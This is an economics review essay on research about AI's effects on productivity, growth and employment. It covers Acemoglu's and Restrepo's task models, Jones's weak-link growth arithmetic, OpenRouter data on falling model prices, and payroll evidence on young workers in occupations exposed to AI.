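The third article in the symposium, *Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), treated machine learning as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which means using available data to fill in missing information. A decision also requires judgment about how much each outcome matters, and someone or something to act on it. Machine prediction can therefore replace a person who mainly predicts, make it worthwhile to automate the whole decision, help a person decide better, or make new decisions possible. London taxi drivers, who studied for years to learn the best routes, lost much of their advantage to navigation apps. Brain surgeons became better at surgery with a device that recognizes cancerous tissue. The effect on radiologists was harder to judge. Image recognition directly affected only two of the 29 tasks in the official description of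 their job, but that count doesn't measure how much of the working day those two fill. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether AI's net effect on labor would be positive or negative. They assumed, however, that machine learning supplied only one part of intelligence, and that people would keep much of the judgment. Language models that write, plan and carry out long tasks have made it much harder to separate machine prediction from human judgment.

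Acemoglu and Restrepo have since applied task models to AI separately, and with very different assumptions about what it will be able to do.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the productivity gain over about ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving in those tasks. He drew on research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by pay, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within the decade, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27 percent in labor costs. Since labor is a little over half of the cost of production, this came to about 14.4 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a total gain of 0.66 percent over the decade.

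The method is sound for small changes, but all its numbers are based on early systems. The 20 percent reflects judgments about the language models of 2023. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom-built system. Firms can now rent a general model and instruct it in plain English. The savings estimates are based on people using a chatbot as an assistant, but METR has since measured AI systems completing long tasks on their own. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research.

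Because the inputs are multiplied together, small changes in them can greatly change the result. For illustration, if AI could affect 40 percent of tasks, firms used it for half of those, and it halved labor costs in them, the same calculation would give a gain of more than 5 percent, about eight times the original. AI's capabilities in 2026 make Acemoglu's figure a poor upper limit, but firms were slow to reorganize around earlier computers, and a capable model raises productivity only when people use it.

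Acemoglu's conclusions about distribution depend less on the exact size of the gain. He expected AI to increase inequality among workers less than earlier automation had, because it affects demographic groups more evenly, but he found no evidence that it would reduce that inequality. He expected the gap between income from capital and income from labor to widen. He also warned that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could harm society even when people are paid to do them.

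In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo instead assumed that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, and asked what happens as computing power keeps growing. He distinguished bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work.

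People can still earn wages in such an economy, but a worker's pay comes to depend on the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Suppose that 100 units of computing power could replace everyone's labor. If the economy uses another 100 units, labor earns half of the combined income. If it uses another 9,900, labor earns 1 percent. Labor's share can fall this way without a fall in pay, because the rest of the economy has grown. In the 2019 model, new tasks could always restore labor's share because people had an advantage in them. In this economy, computers can do the new tasks too, so labor's share approaches zero no matter how many new tasks appear.

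## The 2026 symposium and the evidence on AI and jobs

Restrepo's 2025 paper describes where an economy might end up once computers can do all valuable work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, part of a symposium in the JEP's Summer 2026 issue, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones considers how quickly it could get there. He argues that AI may well speed up growth, but that the tasks it can't yet do will delay most of the gain. The symposium's only other article is about how firms buy and sell AI models. The journal's Fall 2026 issue had no AI symposium.

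Jones warns that the essay is "inherently speculative and will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions," as quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in *AI Links, 8/21/2026* (Kling 2026).

### Why growth could speed up, and why it might not

Jones's case for faster growth starts from a difference between ideas and other goods, which he explained in a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025). Equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but one new idea can make all those workers more productive. Living standards therefore depend on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them.

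If AI can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on population. These AI researchers could design better chips and algorithms, which would make it cheaper to run more of these researchers. They could also design robots to automate physical work. Jones gave an OpenAI model a problem that had taken him a couple of hours at his whiteboard, and it produced the right answer in five minutes.

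The case against faster growth is that average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not change that trend for long. Jones suggests that good ideas are getting harder to find, and that growth would have slowed without these inventions. AI might likewise only keep growth at 2 percent. But none of the earlier inventions could do most of a researcher's work, so this history is weaker evidence about a technology that can.

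### The arithmetic of weak links

The idea of weak links extends the O-ring model from a single product to the whole economy. Economists usually write it as

Y = [s₁ × x₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + s₂ × x₂^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Y is total output, and x₁ and x₂ are the outputs of two groups of tasks, all measured relative to today. s₁ and s₂ are the groups' shares of today's economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. Jones and Tonetti, whose model formalizes the argument, set σ below 1, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

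When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1 ÷ (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂). If AI provides unlimited output of tasks that make up 2 percent of the economy, and the output of all other tasks stays fixed, the first term falls to zero. Y is then 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. If AI does the same for half of the economy, Y is 1 ÷ 0.5, so total output doubles.

| Share of the economy with unlimited output | Total output relative to today, σ = 0.5 | Total output relative to today, σ = 0.2 |
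|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 |

Jones's examples match different columns. In his slides for a talk in May 2026, software is 2 percent of GDP and infinite software makes the country 2 percent richer, as in the column for 0.5. In another of his calculations, which Taylor reports in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), replacing all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19 percent. That matches an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 100 percent.

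Holding the other tasks fixed also makes the gains look small. Workers from the automated half of the work could move to the other half. If they doubled the output of that half, total output would be 4 times today's level with σ at 0.5, and 2.4 times with σ at 0.2. Such a move could take decades, and some of the remaining tasks need land or minerals that extra workers cannot supply. The calculation that holds other tasks fixed is therefore a better guide to the first years than to the long run.

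Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti used a fuller model to estimate the timing. In it, automation raises both output and the production of new ideas, which lead to more automation. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their presentation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that if AI continues the historical pattern, output will be only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040, and an explosion in growth might not be detectable until after 2100.

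The model gives a very different result, growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, if every automated task improves as fast as computer chips have. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) considers even this too slow and predicts at least 30 percent by then, because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The formula doesn't determine when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, so one can accept it and still agree with either Jones or Bayesian Investor. METR's measurements favor early dates for programming and much research, but they are little evidence about building houses or nursing.

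### Jobs, income and danger

Jones applies the same reasoning to single jobs. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists. Ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating even 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise the pay for the rest. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

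Radiology is a good example of a job surviving AI, but not of AI creating demand for it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* attributes the shortage of radiologists partly to an aging population. If AI did three-quarters of the work, a hospital could treat the same number of patients with a quarter of the radiologists. Pay for the remaining tasks could then rise while the number of jobs fell sharply, unless people wanted many more scans.

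Jones doubts that the owners of AI will necessarily receive nearly all income. He said in his 2025 talk that the share of GDP paid to computers had fallen from about 3 to 2 percent over 25 years, even though computers had spread everywhere, because their price fell so fast. In the formula, with σ at 0.5, a tenfold rise in the output of half of all tasks likewise cuts those tasks' share of income from 50 to 9 percent. The other 91 percent goes to whoever supplies the scarce tasks and resources.

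Those people need not be workers, because landowners and firms with little competition can also own what is scarce. Labor's share of American income fell during the same years that the computers' share did. Jones's other reassurance is that an economy in which AI replaces most jobs would be extremely rich, with plenty to redistribute. He calls redistribution a political question and admits that the transition may be hard. He told his San Francisco audience that the labor market wasn't his research subject, so his remarks on jobs deserve less weight than his work on growth.

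Weak links may delay the benefits of AI but could bring its dangers sooner, because large benefits require AI to improve nearly every link, while an attacker has to break only one. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the formula with σ at 0.5, unlimited output from a sector that makes up 2 percent of the economy raises total output by 2 percent. Halving that sector's output lowers the total by about 2 percent, and cutting it by 90 percent lowers the total by 15 percent. The formula leaves out the backups and repairs available in real economies, so the loss might be brief.

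Jones's slides also include a rough estimate of what safety is worth. Economists commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones notes that the estimate leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. He considers spending $100 billion a year on safety, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, easy to justify.

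### The price of AI

The symposium's second article, "The Emerging Market for Intelligence" by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, has data on Jones's assumption that AI will keep getting cheaper. Their data come from OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of AI models. They found that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open-source models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. The leading models changed often, and no model was the most popular for every use.

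A lower price for AI makes it profitable to automate more tasks, but only up to a point. Suppose a firm keeps an employee who writes a report for $30 because the computing for an AI to write it costs $50. If the price falls a thousandfold, the computing costs 5 cents. But if someone must still spend 20 minutes checking the report, at a cost of $10, the total is $10.05, and further price cuts can save at most 5 cents. After that, the number of jobs depends on how reliable the AI is and how many more reports customers want. Cheap AI also differs from the so-so machines of the 2019 model because it saves a lot of money on each task it takes over from workers.

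Buyers' behavior supports the emphasis on reliability. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained heavily used at high prices, while open models handled large volumes of cheaper work. Companies with important work seemed willing to pay for a model they trusted.

OpenRouter's data covers only part of the market. Many firms buy directly from an AI company, and employees use subscriptions that never pass through OpenRouter. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that some apps also keep their usage private. Developers who choose a service built for switching between models probably switch more than others do, so the data may exaggerate turnover. Most importantly for the question of jobs, OpenRouter records which model a developer used, but not whether a person previously did the task.

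### Weak links in programming

Programming is a good place to look for weak links, because AI has become very good at one of its main tasks. Suppose AI lets a company's programmers write 180 percent more code. If coding is 36 percent of the work behind a release and σ is 0.5, the weak-link formula gives only about 30 percent more releases. The increase is smaller because someone must still decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it.

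Measuring only the amount of code would therefore exaggerate AI's effect on output, especially because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs. Even the extra releases will add little if customers don't want more software. Autor described this kind of limit on demand in farming.

### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) uses ADP's records on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment by age.

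They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline result is that young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

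Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people. Base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's records of requests to its Claude models, people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to assist with their work.

Employment also fell for young workers in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. This fits Autor's 2015 argument about tacit knowledge better than his 2024 view that AI is good at exactly what older computers couldn't do.

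Other differences between these occupations could explain part of the gap. Exposed occupations employ more educated people, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu 2026) looks at a more uniform group. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and, by design, includes only firms that survived. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026), the three economists add that their estimates became more sensitive to technical choices once they accounted for each firm's overall hiring. They describe the results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

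In a review for Brookings, Jed Kolko considers the evidence inconclusive and thinks it is too early to say that AI has harmed particular groups. Researchers measure exposure to AI in several ways, which give conflicting results. Many clerical jobs, for example, rank high when exposure is measured by what AI could do but low when it is measured by how much workers use it. Companies' explanations are unreliable too, because chief executives would rather attribute a hiring freeze to AI than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic.

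Kolko also cites studies that seem to contradict the payroll data. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. That doesn't rule out a problem for young people, since a fall in hiring at the youngest ages would barely show up in a survey of all workers. A more serious difficulty is Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet's finding that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and at about the time interest rates rose.

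Kolko was discussing the 2025 version of the payroll study, and the updated results address part of this objection. The gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and by November 2022 exposed occupations were already back to roughly where they had been before the pandemic. Higher interest rates also don't obviously explain why the declines are concentrated among young workers and in occupations where AI automates tasks. AI is therefore probably one of the causes, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the 19 percent it explains.

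### Labor's share of income

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, and labor's share has declined over the long run.

The 2019 model would predict a further fall in the labor share if automation were outpacing new tasks. But the share was already very low in 2022, before most firms had used a language model, and economists already had several explanations for the decline. Market power or a change in the mix of industries could lower the share again. The measure also leaves out the earnings of self-employed people. It counts the depreciation of equipment as part of total income, so a boom in short-lived computers can push the share down. To attribute a new fall to AI, researchers would need to show that pay fell further behind value added in firms or industries that used more AI, and that this hadn't already been happening before they used it.

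### How people use the arguments

Both optimists and pessimists about jobs use ideas that the journal's authors developed. Teddy Tawil (2026) divides forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He counts Acemoglu among the patient, who expect change over several decades. He puts Autor among the excited, though only as someone who thinks large-scale job creation is possible. Tawil also credits Restrepo's teaching with shaping his own thinking.

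To illustrate the case for alarm, Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Productivity rises, but the kiosks create too little new work for the people who lost their jobs, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument about so-so technology. The case for optimism relies on the creation of new tasks. Tawil opens by claiming that three in five jobs in 2018 belonged to professions that had arisen since 1940. This overstates the finding of Autor and his co-authors, who estimated how many people worked under new job titles, many of which were specialties within old professions.

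Jones's essay has mostly attracted readers who expect slow change. Taylor uses it to argue that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two, and Kling calls it "a fairly standard economist's take". But slow growth doesn't mean that few people will lose their jobs. In the 2019 model, total pay falls when automation removes 5 percent of labor's tasks and raises output by only 2 percent. So anyone who expects weak growth from AI has another reason to worry about wages, unless AI also automates very little.

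In one of the boldest forecasts of job losses, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the payroll data, employment of the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent in the three and a half years to June 2026. It would have to fall much faster to be down by half by the end of the decade. The data can't rule that out, because they cover only a few months in which firms could have used the AI systems of 2026.
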